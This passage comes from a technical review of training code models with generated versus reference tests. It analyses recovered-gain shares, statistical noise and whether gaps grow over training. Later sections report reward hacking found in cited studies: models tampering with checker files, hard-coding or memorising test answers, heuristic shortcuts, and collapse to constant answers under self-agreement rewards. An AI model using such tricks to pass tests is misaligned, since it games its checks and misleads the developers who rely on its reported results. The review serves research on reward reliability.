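A share of 100% means that generated tests helped the policy as much as reference tests did, 0% means that they had no effect, and a negative share means that training with them made the policy worse. For example, ZeroCoder's 7-billion-parameter model rose from 34.7 to 43.2 with reference tests and to 42.2 with generated tests and ten labelled problems, so it recovered 7.5 of 8.5 points, or 88%. The table applies the formula to the averages that Fan and colleagues report.

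| ZeroCoder experiment | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference arm's gain, in points | 3.6 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| Share: fixed tests written in advance | −25% | −16% | −42% |
| Share: fresh tests from an untrained tester | −39% | −2% | −21% |
| Share: average of four label-free rules | 38% | 74% | 26% |
| Share: best label-free rule | 61% | 84% | 60% |
| Share: recalibrated rule, ten labelled problems | 86% | 108% | 88% |

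The row for the best label-free rule shows the winner for each model, chosen after the results were in, so the row above it is a better guide to what to expect without trusted tests.

For UTRL the share is about 93%. The untrained score behind that figure is an inference. Different rows of Lee and colleagues' table of best-of-N gains imply values from 6.7% to 8.0%, but the share stays between 92% and 93% across that range. The share can't be calculated for CURE's label-free run because Wang and colleagues describe the two gains as comparable but don't report them.

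The recovered share was much lower in two of the comparisons described earlier. Gorinski and colleagues' automatic tests recovered 33% of the gain on MBPP. With an ordinary GRPO update, Xu and colleagues' agreement reward recovered 23% of the gain from public tests for Qwen3-4B and 11% for Qwen3-8B.

The ratio becomes unreliable when reference tests bring little improvement. In ZeroCoder, Qwen3-4B's test-writing score rose by 1 point in the reference arm and by 1.5 points with ten labelled problems, so the ratio is 150% even though the two gains differ by only half a point. In *HARDTESTGEN*, training on TACO's tests lowered the score by 1.5 points and training on the generated suite raised it by 0.9, which gives a ratio of −60% for the arm that did better.

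The size of the gap also depends on the metric. UTRL's share falls from 93% to about two-thirds if the score is the average fraction of tests passed. A share of 100% would only mean matching the reference arm, which may itself have trained on poor tests.

### Could the gaps be chance?

In UTRL, the model trained with reference tests solved about 150 of 945 problems, and the model trained with generated tests solved about 145. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary across different sets of similar problems. For a score p on n problems it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1.2 percentage points for each model here. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, almost three times the observed gap. A 95% interval for the difference would run from 2.7 points in favor of the generated tests to 3.9 points in favor of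 the reference tests.

Independence is a poor assumption here, though. It implies that the two models have only about 23 solved problems in common (15.3% of 15.9% of 945). Both started as the same model and attempted the same problems, so they probably solve many of the same easy ones.

A paired analysis uses this overlap by counting only the problems that one model solves and the other fails, since the rest don't show which model is better. If there are d such problems, the standard error of the difference is roughly √d/945. Suppose the two models have 110 solved problems in common. The reference arm then solves 40 that the other misses and the generated arm solves 35, so d is 75 and the standard error is 0.9 points. With 130 in common, d is 35 and the standard error is 0.6 points. This makes the comparison two or three times as precise and requires no further training, only a list of which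 problems each model solved. Even so, the gap would be no larger than one standard error.

ZeroCoder's averages are noisier than they look, since solving one more problem in either of the two 60-problem APPS sets raises them by 0.28 points. The smallest model's gap and Qwen3-4B's lead are both smaller than the change from solving two more of these problems.

The −42% in the table also depends on these small sets. After training on fixed tests, the 7-billion-parameter model solved five fewer of the easiest APPS problems and eight fewer of the hardest. Those 13 problems account for the whole 3.6-point drop, while gains and losses on the other four scores cancel out. Tests from an untrained tester lowered the average for all three models, so it seems fairly safe to say that this kind of training does not help, though how much harm it does is far less certain.

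Judging by the printed percentages, the LiveCodeBench and MBPP scores come from 166 and 378 problems. If the arms are treated as independent, the difference between two of ZeroCoder's averages has a standard error of about two points. This uncertainty affects both the gap and the denominator of the share. With ten labelled problems, the smallest model's share is 86%, but it would be 67% if the reference arm had scored one point higher and 119% if that arm had scored one point lower.

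### How much do training runs differ?

More evaluation problems would not remove the variation that comes from training. Two runs with identical settings sample different programs, receive different rewards and produce different models. Lee et al. and Fan et al. each report a single result per arm, so their scores do not show how large this variation is.

Wang and colleagues report standard errors of 0.1 to 0.4 points for the programs written by their 14-billion-parameter CURE model. They evaluated one trained model 16 times, so these errors cover the randomness in sampling programs but not the choice of problems or the training run. On CodeContests, the reported standard error is 0.3 points, but a different set of 200 problems could easily shift the score by about three points. Of the studies compared here, only Xu and colleagues report repeated runs, and their scores varied by less than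 half a point.

Fan and colleagues' tables can roughly substitute for repeated runs. They trained each model twice with each of the four fixed selection rules, once without labels and once with the ten labelled problems. If so few labels make almost no difference, the two runs in each pair are nearly repeats. Across the twelve pairs, the change ranges from −2.7 to +1.1 points, with a typical size (root mean square) of 1.2 points. With ten labelled problems, the recalibrated version differed from the reference arm by 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0 points, all smaller than the typical change between paired runs.

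This variation also shows how much chance may have helped the best label-free rule. If four equally good rules varied by this much, the best would beat their average by almost a point through chance. For the smallest model, that is about a quarter of the gain from reference tests. For the largest model, using the winning rule's score from the run with ten labelled problems would lower the share from 60% to 28%.

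UTRL gives a similar reason for caution. An earlier version of the paper reported a score of 14.1% for the arm trained with generated tests, and the revised version reports 15.3%. That 1.2-point change is twice the current gap between the generated and reference arms, although the experiment may have changed between versions.

*Code-A1* (2026), which trains a test writer and a program writer against each other, reports another near-tie. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on fixed tests from four sources: human annotators, an untrained test writer, a test writer trained by imitation, and the method's own test writer. The average score over three benchmarks was 56.75% with the method's own tests, 56.23% with human tests, and 56.22% with tests from the imitation-trained writer. *Code-A1* treats the first result as evidence that its tests can replace human ones, but they led by half a point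 overall, ahead on two benchmarks and very slightly behind on the third. Tests from the imitation-trained writer also did about as well as human tests, so training the two models against each other may have contributed little.

### Showing that two arms are equal

None of this shows that the gaps are zero. A small enough experiment would fail to detect a gap of any size, so its null result shouldn't count in favor of generated tests.

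An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the arms are equal. Researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and can claim equivalence only if the data rule out anything larger. At the usual 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the margin.

Suppose the margin for UTRL is one point and the two models solved 110 of the same problems. The interval then runs from a 0.9-point lead for the generated tests to a 2.1-point deficit, which exceeds the margin, so UTRL fails the test. The interval does support a weaker claim: if we take the reference arm's gain of 8.7 points as given, a deficit of at most 2.1 points means that the policy trained on generated tests recovered at least three-quarters of that gain.

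Passing an equivalence test would take a much larger experiment. To have an 80% chance of passing when the two rewards really are equal, the standard error must be about a third of the margin. If the two models' results differ on one problem in twenty, a one-point margin requires about 4,300 evaluation problems. Training would also have to be repeated, with around a dozen runs for each reward if runs vary as much as ZeroCoder's pairs suggest.

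A fixed margin in points can also be too wide when the gain from reference tests is small. One point is 11% of that gain in UTRL, but 28% for ZeroCoder's smallest model. Setting the margin as a fraction of the gain from reference tests would make more sense. Someone who only wants to know whether generated tests are good enough could also use a one-sided statistical test, since it doesn't matter to them if generated tests do better.

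### Which trusted labels remain

The arms also differ in how much trusted information they use, and the methods' names don't reliably show this. The October 2026 survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* separates the information available during training, while writing tests, and in the final evaluation. It gives the example of PyTester, which writes tests from only a description and a function signature, but whose training reward requires a reference program. Calling the method "code-free" would hide that requirement.

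CURE and UTRL also each avoid one kind of reference material but rely on another. UTRL uses reference solutions to filter its tests, and Lee and colleagues used reference solutions for another 1,000 problems to choose how long to train.

The survey records access to information separately for each experimental variant because it can differ within a paper. ZeroCoder's variants, for example, range from using ten labelled problems to using none. The table lists the main variants that use generated tests and, for ZeroCoder, gives the range across its three models.

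| Generated arm | Trusted information | What it does | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, label-free run | Reference tests for CURE's training problems | Trains the test writer beforehand | No figure |
| UTRL | A reference solution for each of 15,249 problems | Trains the test writer and removes wrong tests | 93% |
| ZeroCoder, recalibrated rule | Reference solutions and tests for ten problems | Adjusts the selection rule and supplies a few rewards | 86% to 108% |
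| ZeroCoder, best fixed rule with labels | The same ten problems | Supplies a few rewards | 32% to 68% |
| ZeroCoder, best label-free rule | None during training | Final scores determine which rule to report | 60% to 84% |
| ZeroCoder, fixed tests written in advance | None | Nothing | −42% to −16% |

Even the best label-free rule uses trusted information, because it was chosen based on its final scores on reference tests. The arm with fixed tests does not have this advantage.

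The highest shares come from arms in which trusted information affects the reward on nearly every problem. UTRL uses a solution for each problem directly. ZeroCoder has labels for only ten problems, but it uses them to adjust the rule that sets the rewards for all the others. When the labels were used only to reward those ten problems, the shares were much lower. This suggests that how the labels are used matters more than their number.

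Labels alone are not enough, however. Without the reward for tests that catch altered programs, ZeroCoder's recalibrated version recovered 33%, 58% and 7% of the gain, in order of model size, even though it still had its ten labelled problems. The automatic tests of Gorinski and colleagues based every expected output on a reference solution and still recovered only a third of the gain on MBPP, though their much weaker policy and different kind of training problem may explain this.

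It is also unclear whether removing all labels has a fixed effect. Among the label-free arms, the share ranges from −42% to 84%, depending on the model and on how the method turns passes and failures into a reward. Within ZeroCoder, the selection rule made more difference than ten labelled problems did, at least when the best rule is compared with fixed tests. That comparison also adds training for the tester, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

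Ranking methods across studies would be even less reliable. UTRL's 93% is slightly higher than the 88% for ZeroCoder's largest model, but two more solved problems in one of the 60-problem sets would reverse the order. The denominators also differ because the reference arms were trained differently. ZeroCoder's also learned to write tests and earned its reward only by passing every test for an APPS problem, while UTRL's wrote only programs and earned partial reward on TACO problems. A method can therefore have a higher share because its tests are better or because its reference arm gained less than it could have.

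## Does the gap widen as training goes on?

Most comparisons of generated and reference tests end within a few hundred training steps. Wang and colleagues measured CURE's label-free run after 150 steps, Fan and colleagues also trained for 150, and Lee and colleagues trained UTRL's policy for about 330. No published experiment on code has shown the gap growing over a longer run, and one that looked for growing errors over 800 steps found none. In mathematics, however, rewarding a model for agreeing with itself worked about as well for hundreds of steps as rewarding it for matching the true answers, but further training ruined the model. Whether generated tests pose the same risk depends on the kind of errors they make.

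### Random errors and errors that repeat

Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the program is correct. If tests randomly accept wrong programs at a rate f and reject correct ones at a rate g, correct programs earn J = 1 − f − g more reward on average than wrong ones. According to *Rate or Fate?*, the policy keeps improving as long as J is above zero, but more slowly than with perfect tests. The paper estimates that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5. By the same rule, training on tests with the error rates of *Klear-CodeTest*, where J is 0.79, would take about a quarter more steps than training on perfect tests. With random errors, then, a gap between policies trained on generated tests and on reference tests would open early and later close.

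False rejects slow training most near the end. In the model that *Rate or Fate?* analyses, the share of wrong programs after t steps eventually falls as 1/t² without false rejects, but only as 1/t with them. False rejects keep the standard deviation of the rewards higher, which weakens the large negative advantage that GRPO would otherwise give a rare wrong program.

A systematic error depends on some property of the program. The test "`[1, 2, 3]` gives 2" accepts the sorting bug every time, so a policy can learn to write that bug more often. It can't learn to get more random errors in its favor, because those don't depend on what it writes.

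### How a small gap can grow

The following illustration uses invented numbers. At the start, 30% of the policy's programs are correct, 5% have a bug that the generated tests never catch, and 65% are wrong in ways that all tests catch. The reference tests catch both kinds of wrong program. Each share then grows in proportion to

exp(reward × time),

and dividing by the total brings the shares back to 100%. *Rate or Fate?* derives this kind of growth for a version of the update that penalises large changes to the policy. Ordinary GRPO follows a more complicated rule, so the time units don't correspond to a number of training steps.

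With reference tests, the share of correct programs at time t is 0.3eᵗ / (0.3eᵗ + 0.7). With generated tests that accept every correct program but miss the bug, it is 0.3eᵗ / (0.35eᵗ + 0.65), because programs with the bug get the same reward as correct ones. The table gives the percentage of correct programs for both, for tests with random errors (f and g both 10%), and for tests that miss the bug and also reject a tenth of the correct programs at random.

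| Time | Reference tests | Random errors | One bug always passes | One bug always passes, correct programs earn 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 53.8 | 48.8 | 50.9 | 48.4 |
| 2 | 76.0 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 64.0 |
| 5 | 98.5 | 95.9 | 84.7 | 77.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 85.7 | 68.8 |
| 20 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.7 | 44.8 |

If the generated tests always pass one bug and never reject a correct program, the reference arm leads by 2.9 points at time 1, 7.5 at time 2 and 13.8 at time 5. The gap then settles at about 14 points, because the bug and the correct programs earn equal rewards and stay in their original ratio of one to six. The arms would look comparable in a comparison that ended at time 1, when the generated arm has recovered 88% of the gain from reference tests. ZeroCoder's largest model recovered the same share with ten labelled problems.

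It would also rank the two kinds of error in the wrong order. At time 1, the tests with random errors are 5.0 points behind the reference tests, further behind than the tests with the blind spot. By time 10, the tests with random errors have almost caught up with the reference tests.

Adding false rejects to the blind spot makes the outcome much worse. Accuracy peaks near 77% around time 5 and falls to 45% by time 20, while the mean reward rises from about 0.90 to 0.96. Accuracy starts to fall once the mean reward passes 0.9, because correct programs then earn less than average. The update makes them less common, and the bug that always earns 1 replaces them. Up to time 2, the run looks like a slower version of the reference arm.

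Something similar could happen without any wrong tests. If the tests contain only small inputs, slow programs pass nearly every time, while attempts at a fast algorithm often contain a mistake and fail. The policy would then get a higher reward by writing slow programs.

### Adding random errors to code rewards

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on MBPP's 374 training problems and added random errors to the results of trusted tests. With a set probability, they reversed every pass or fail result for a group of programs, and they redrew these errors each time a problem came up. They then scored the policy on 90 other problems, without added errors, by the average share of tests passed minus a small penalty for bad formatting.

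Training without errors reached an average score of 0.890 over the evaluations at steps 239 and 259, up from 0.487 for the untrained model. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than a point. Reversing 25% lowered it by 1.4 points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 2.0 points, about 5% of the gain from training. Reversing 40% or more lowered it substantially. These losses are uncertain, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

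The arithmetic helps explain this tolerance. Reversing all the results in a group reverses every advantage, so with a reversal probability p, the average update is 1 − 2p times its normal strength. When p is 30%, that factor is 0.4, which would slow training by a factor of 2.5 under the simple rule. The runs without errors reached their best score at about step 209 on average, so a run slowed that much did not have time to catch up completely. The slowed run probably came so close because most of the improvement happens early.

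The arrangement of the errors mattered too. At an error rate of 10%, reversing whole groups left a final score of 0.883, almost the same as the 0.884 without errors, while reversing individual test results independently left 0.852. Independent errors disturb the comparison between programs in most groups, whereas reversing a whole group leaves the other groups intact. Plesner and colleagues also reversed one test's results for every program in a group, which left a score of 0.881. This arrangement most closely resembles a wrong generated test, which misjudges programs across the whole group. However, most of these settings had only one or two runs. A real wrong test also stays wrong when the problem comes up again, and Plesner and colleagues say their design doesn't cover persistent errors of that sort.

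They came closer to such errors by replacing test execution with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 when the tests were run. A judge's mistakes depend on what the program looks like, so the policy could in principle learn to exploit them. However, the weaker judge also made more mistakes overall, and there was only one run with each judge.

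*Rate or Fate?* trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems for two passes through the data and found that the harm from a negative J carried over to problems outside the training set.

A model's score can fall during training even with reliable tests. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on trusted tests with no added errors, its score peaked at 0.658 around step 59 and fell to 0.505 by the last evaluation. With 10% of groups reversed, the final score was slightly higher, at 0.542. Someone who saw only the second run might have blamed the errors for the decline. Measuring whether the gap widens therefore requires accuracy curves for training on both generated and reference tests.

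### A blind spot that a real test suite already had

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that repeat, using blind spots already in MBPP. One arm was rewarded with MBPP's reference tests, which are the weaker tests here, with about three per problem. The other used the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per problem, which were generated automatically. Both arms trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, with five runs each. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, including 1.5 points as the largest acceptable loss.

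The arm trained with generated tests finished 0.20 points ahead on 292 held-out problems, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points behind to 0.74 ahead. Both arms were scored on those problems' extra tests, which should, if anything, favour the arm trained on tests of that kind. The result therefore meets the margin, but it doesn't show that the two rewards are equally good.

False accepts also showed no sign of becoming more common among rewarded programs. In the arm trained on MBPP's own tests, 14.5% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training, and 15.2% in the last. These figures overstate how many programs were wrong. An audit could confirm that only about half of the failing programs were wrong, and some of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty.

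The illustration predicts a flat share of false accepts when a bug always passes and there are no false rejects. In that column, one passing program in seven (about 14%) has the bug at every point. The gap in accuracy still widens, because programs with the bug and correct programs both replace the programs that the tests catch. So a stable share of false accepts doesn't rule out a growing gap, but it counts against the more damaging case in which programs with the bug displace correct ones.

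The policy also improved too little to reveal a large gap. The two arms gained between 2.3 and 2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems. In the illustration, the reference arm also leads by only about 0.2 points when it has gained 2.5. This match is a coincidence, since the starting shares are invented, but the illustration shows how small the gap can be when a policy has improved only a little.

Zhang then doubled the length of training to 800 steps for two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with three runs per arm. Zhang mainly measured how often every passing program in a group was a false accept. In such a group, GRPO gives a positive advantage only to programs that fail the extra tests. In the 400-step runs, this had happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program. It did not become more common for either model over 800 steps.

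The result is stronger for the deepseek model, where the experiment would probably have detected a rise of about 0.4 points per 100 steps. For the Llama model, it would have missed a rise of four points over the whole run about 63% of the time. The runs also used the same 250 problems as before, so they provide no evidence about problems with worse tests. Still, these runs are the best evidence on code that a fixed test suite with known blind spots can be used for a long time without the gap growing much.

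### Errors that a policy learns to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) give examples in which the blind spots did take over, though their task was arithmetic, not code. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, they trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps to add and subtract decimal numbers. With correct rewards, the share of right answers rose from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then added one kind of error at a time to the rewards, while still tracking how many answers were actually right.

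Random errors delayed training but left the final accuracy about the same, whether the reward accepted 20% of wrong answers or rejected 50% of correct ones. Systematic false rejects had the same effect. In the most extreme case, the reward rejected every answer written in English. This ruled out nearly all correct answers at first, but the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving.

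Systematic false accepts did lasting damage. In one setting, the reward accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one. By about step 50, nearly all the models' wrong answers were close enough to pass. Almost every answer then earned the reward, so the advantages vanished and accuracy levelled off well below 90%. This setting seems the closest parallel to weak tests in code, which often accept programs that are nearly right.

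In another setting, the reward accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model began writing code with an invented output instead of doing the calculation, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether answers containing the word tended, before training, to be better or worse than other answers. When they repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases, those that went with wrong answers led to collapse if they were common and mostly faded away if they were rare.

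Without false rejects, the illustration keeps the undetected error and the correct answers in a fixed ratio, so it can't produce the collapse with "python". The difference is probably that the illustration treats one problem in isolation, while a real policy uses the same parameters for every problem. On a problem the policy never solves, only the trick earns the reward, and the habit can then spread to problems it used to get right. A bug specific to one problem is less able to spread this way than a general habit, such as ignoring large inputs.

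The amount of error at the start of training did not reliably predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues cut the range of accepted wrong answers in half, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. Fewer wrong answers passed at first, but the results after training were worse, especially for OLMo3-7B, apparently because the one-sided range taught the model to err in one direction. Similarly, a generated test suite that accepts fewer wrong programs than another could still give worse results over a long training run.

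### When agreement replaces the answer

The clearest case of a gap opening late comes from mathematics. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without the true answers. The model wrote 32 answers to each question, and each answer that matched the most common one earned the reward. In a separate run, they trained the model with the true answers.

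On DAPO, a set of difficult maths questions, the two arms improved together at first, with no sign of a problem at step 300. The arm with true answers kept improving on held-out competition problems, but accuracy in the arm rewarded for agreement peaked after around 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. After 1,200 steps, that arm's model gave 1 as the final answer to every question, along with incoherent text. Giving the same answer every time earns full reward because all 32 answers agree.

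*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar case from training on science questions. At step 846, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after finding the right formula. The model could still solve these problems, but training had led it to give final answers that ignored its own work.

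Collapse did not always occur. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on MATH-12K, which has easier questions, rewarding the model for agreeing with itself improved it about as much as rewarding true answers. Training on the easiest third of DAPO also avoided collapse over three passes through the data. On these questions the model soon agreed with itself about 90% of the time, so it could gain little more reward by agreeing more. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so labelled questions making up 1% of the data were enough to show when to stop training.

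Tests make this kind of collapse harder in code. A program that always returns 0 fails any test that expects something else, and a separately trained test writer isn't trained to expect 0 every time. The danger is greater when one model writes both the programs and the tests, as in ZeroCoder. If its programs always returned 0 and its tests always expected 0, the model would earn the full reward for its programs. It could also earn the reward for catching altered programs, because a program changed to return 1 would fail those tests. Fan and colleagues' results, which cover 150 steps, show no sign of this. Xu and colleagues' agreement reward has a simpler form of the same weakness, since sixteen programs that all return 0 agree on every input.

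### What the code comparisons can show

How far the policy moves in a step depends on the batch size, learning rate and number of problems, so a decline after step 400 in mathematics doesn't mean that a comparison on code is safe until step 400. In ZeroCoder, 150 steps of 32 problems amount to between three and five passes through the problems that survived the filter, which gives a persistent bug only a few chances to be rewarded. Errors can still become dominant in that time, as they did within 50 steps in the arithmetic experiments. The short code runs are therefore decent evidence against a fast collapse, but poor evidence about whether a slow one would occur.

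A final score also can't show whether a gap is widening or narrowing, and the main comparisons report only final results for the two arms. *HARDTESTGEN* reports the best early checkpoint of each run, which would hide any later decline. In longer experiments on code, Zhang compared two fixed test suites and evaluated both arms every 100 steps, and Plesner and colleagues published training curves with and without artificial errors. Neither experiment used tests that a model generated during training.

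### Tests that improve with the policy

All the columns of the illustration assume that the tests never change. If the test writer instead discovers the undetected bug at time 2, in the version with no false rejects, solutions with the bug get no reward from then on and their share shrinks. At time 5, the generated arm would be 0.7 points behind the reference arm, compared with 13.8 if the tests had stayed the same. A test writer can therefore miss bugs at first, as long as it catches each one before it becomes common.

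Delay can do harm, however, because GRPO can only reinforce programs that the policy still writes. If 1% of its programs for a problem are correct, a group of eight contains a correct one only about 8% of the time. If none are correct, GRPO has nothing correct to reinforce, even with better tests.

UTRL and ZeroCoder both try to keep the tests up to date, though UTRL's second round of test-writer training came too late to affect its policy's reported score. Fan and colleagues alternate between updating the model as a program writer and as a test writer. They raise the weight of the reward for catching altered programs from 1.0 to 1.5 over the course of training, so that the model learns to write valid tests first and more demanding ones later. Their recalibrated rule also selected fewer wrong programs during training than the fixed rules did.

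But updating the reward offers no protection if the update only reflects the policy's current answers. When Shafayat and colleagues kept taking the majority answers from the model as it changed, training on DAPO collapsed. Training stayed stable when they instead took the majority answers once, from the model before training, and kept them fixed. This version performed about as well as the other had before its collapse. Some of the fixed answers were wrong, but the policy couldn't change them.

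UTRL and the recalibrated version of ZeroCoder differ from that failed run because trusted solutions or labels guide their updates. The arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues suggest that even occasional checks can help. Using the correct reward in one step out of ten largely repaired the runs that had levelled off, while the runs that had collapsed needed it in every second step.

Purely label-free methods have to detect the problem from the policy's own output. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, which detects when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes fixed. The survey notes that the reward in such methods still depends on the model's own answers. For code, a test writer that improves without trusted labels might keep the gap small for longer than a fixed one,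 but ZeroCoder's label-free runs, which come closest to trying this, stopped after 150 steps.

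## Can equal scores hide a drift away from correct programs?

Two policies can have equal benchmark scores even though one of them writes more and more wrong programs that earn the training reward. Hidden drift is a growing gap between how often a policy's programs earn that reward and how often they are correct. The main comparisons of generated and reference tests report too little data to rule it out. In a rough estimate from UTRL's figures, the gap grows from about 30 to 48 percentage points during training, but a policy trained on reference tests might show the same rise if its programs were run on UTRL's tests.

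Scores can mislead partly because an average hides which programs fail. Suppose two policies start from a model that solves 50 of 100 problems, and both end up solving 56. The first solves six new problems and still solves the original 50. The second solves 16 new problems but has also learned to ignore repeated numbers, so it fails ten easy problems that the starting model solved. Only a list of the problems each policy solved would reveal the new bug.

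The benchmark's tests may also miss the same cases as the reward tests. If neither suite includes a list whose largest number appears twice, a program with the sorting bug earns full reward in training and counts as correct in the evaluation. This could easily happen, because language models wrote inputs for many of the suites used in training and in benchmarks. For example, Lee and colleagues scored UTRL's policy on TACO's tests, whose inputs also come from a language model.

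Even a perfect benchmark measures only how good the policy is now. In the growth illustration, a bug that did little harm at first did much more later.

### What audits of trained models found

In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models for programming contests on tasks, solutions and tests written by language models. To get the expected output for a test, they ran several candidate programs on the input and took the most common output. They checked this method on 500 real tasks from a verified version of TACO, with 20 tests each. With eight candidate programs, the most common output was wrong for 5.27% of the tests.

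Their reward was based on the fraction of tests passed, so errors at this rate would lower a correct program's reward by about 5% on average. Under the all-tests-pass reward, the same program would get zero reward on about two-thirds of 20-test suites if the errors were independent.

The error rate may differ on the synthetic tasks used for training. When people checked 150 of those used for fine-tuning, they found wrong expected outputs in 12.7%. Nearly all of these errors came from tests with an empty expected output, and Wu and colleagues added a filter to remove such tests. The estimated error rate also varies between experiments on real tasks. With four candidate programs from a single model, the vote was wrong 5.6% of the time in one experiment and 10.1% in another. Taking two programs from each of two models reduced the 10.1% to about 7.5%, presumably because programs from the same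 model tend to share mistakes.

After training, Wu and colleagues read 700 of the model's answers to LiveCodeBench problems and found a shortcut in 60 of them. In 56 cases the program contained memorised sample answers, and in four it returned a constant or made a similarly empty guess. Of these 60 programs, 59 failed all the hidden tests, and the other also contained a correct general algorithm. Shortcuts of this kind therefore did almost nothing to raise the benchmark score. (The paper counts 566 passing programs among the 700, or 81%, which does not fit the 56% to 63% that its models score on these problems. The finding about the 60 shortcuts does not depend on that total.)

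This audit can't rule out hidden drift, though. A program with the sorting bug looks like a genuine attempt to solve the problem, so a reader searching for memorised answers could easily miss it. The audit also covers only benchmark problems and only the model after reinforcement learning. Counting shortcuts in solutions to the training problems at several points during training would show whether they were earning reward and becoming more common.

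*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tracked both the training reward and a true reward during training. Its models had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, a puzzle whose answer a computer can check exactly. They could also tamper with the files that defined the puzzle and checked the answer. The training reward came mainly from running those files. For the true reward, the researchers compared the answer with the original puzzle, and they used the result only for measurement.

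The researchers first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models. Six got better at the puzzle, while two learned to earn the training reward without solving it. They then repeated the experiment, but fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 example answers from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept only answers that passed the tests, but 1.2% of those passed by cheating.

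This small share was enough to change the result for several models that had not cheated before. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began reinforcement learning with a cheating rate near zero, started to cheat within 100 steps, and cheated on 96% of the puzzles by the final evaluation. Its training reward kept rising while its true reward collapsed, so the training reward alone would have suggested success. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the same reinforcement learning kept cheating near zero and raised the true reward to about 0.78.

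The behavior also spread to ordinary programming problems. A language-model judge checked whether Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval programs copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers to pass them. Among the programs that passed those tests, it flagged 4% from the original model and 41% from the model trained on the puzzle.

In the main comparisons of generated and reference tests, the policy had no such files to edit, so these rates don't apply there. The differences between models still matter, though. Llama-3.1-8B saw the same examples and reward as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but its cheating rate stayed near zero, so finding no drift in one policy is weak evidence that another hasn't drifted.

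Hiding some tests from the policy helps catch incorrect programs, but some still get through. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave already trained coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems with most of their tests, withholding up to ten per problem. They looked for memorised answers, altered tests, and heuristic solutions, which work on many inputs without solving the problem in general. A heuristic solution might search every possibility on small inputs and return 0 on large ones, where 0 is usually right.

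On the 145 problems without known faults in their tests, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote six heuristic solutions that passed the visible tests. Three of them also passed the withheld tests. No program with memorised answers passed the withheld tests on these problems. The withheld tests were a random part of the same suite as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps in coverage. A benchmark has the same weakness if its tests come from the same source as the reward.

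### When the reference tests are at fault

The other nine problems in *EvilGenie* had faulty tests. Some tests accepted only one of several valid answers, and others used inputs that broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's agent Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine problems, compared with one of the other 145. When a test accepts only one arbitrary answer, hard-coding it may be the only way to pass. In training, reference tests like these would reward shortcuts and reject correct programs.

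Work on security gives the clearest evidence of how often correct programs fail human-written tests. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had coding agents add features to real software projects whose original code once had a security flaw. The projects' maintainers had written tests when they fixed the flaw. A language model wrote a second suite, which the researchers kept only if it ran cleanly on both the flawed and fixed versions and at least one test failed on the first and passed on the second.

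The comparison covers 2,450 agent-written programs that worked as requested, of which 635 were secure and 1,815 were not. The human-written tests rejected 16.7% of the secure programs, while the generated tests rejected 2.8%. Both suites caught about 98% of the insecure programs, so the generated tests did not reject fewer secure programs by being more lenient.

When the human-written tests rejected correct programs, about two-thirds of the rejections came from tests that required some detail of the maintainers' own fix. One project, markdownify, converts web pages to plain text and marks a level-three heading with three # signs. A page with a level-9,999,999 heading could make the program use up its memory. The maintainers' fix treats any level above six as six, and their test required that output for a level-ten heading. Four agent-written programs failed because they printed such headings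 as ordinary text, which is just as safe. All four passed the generated tests, which checked that the output stayed small.

These error rates depend on how the researchers decided which programs were secure. The two suites gave the same verdict on 93% of the programs, and Wang and colleagues accepted it. A language-model judge ran an attack on each of the rest, and the researchers checked 33 of its rulings by hand and overturned two. A secure program that both suites rejected would count as insecure, so both false-reject rates may be too low. The 16.7% figure is probably not typical of reference tests for contest problems, because the maintainers wrote their tests to confirm one particular fix, while contest tests are meant to grade any solution.

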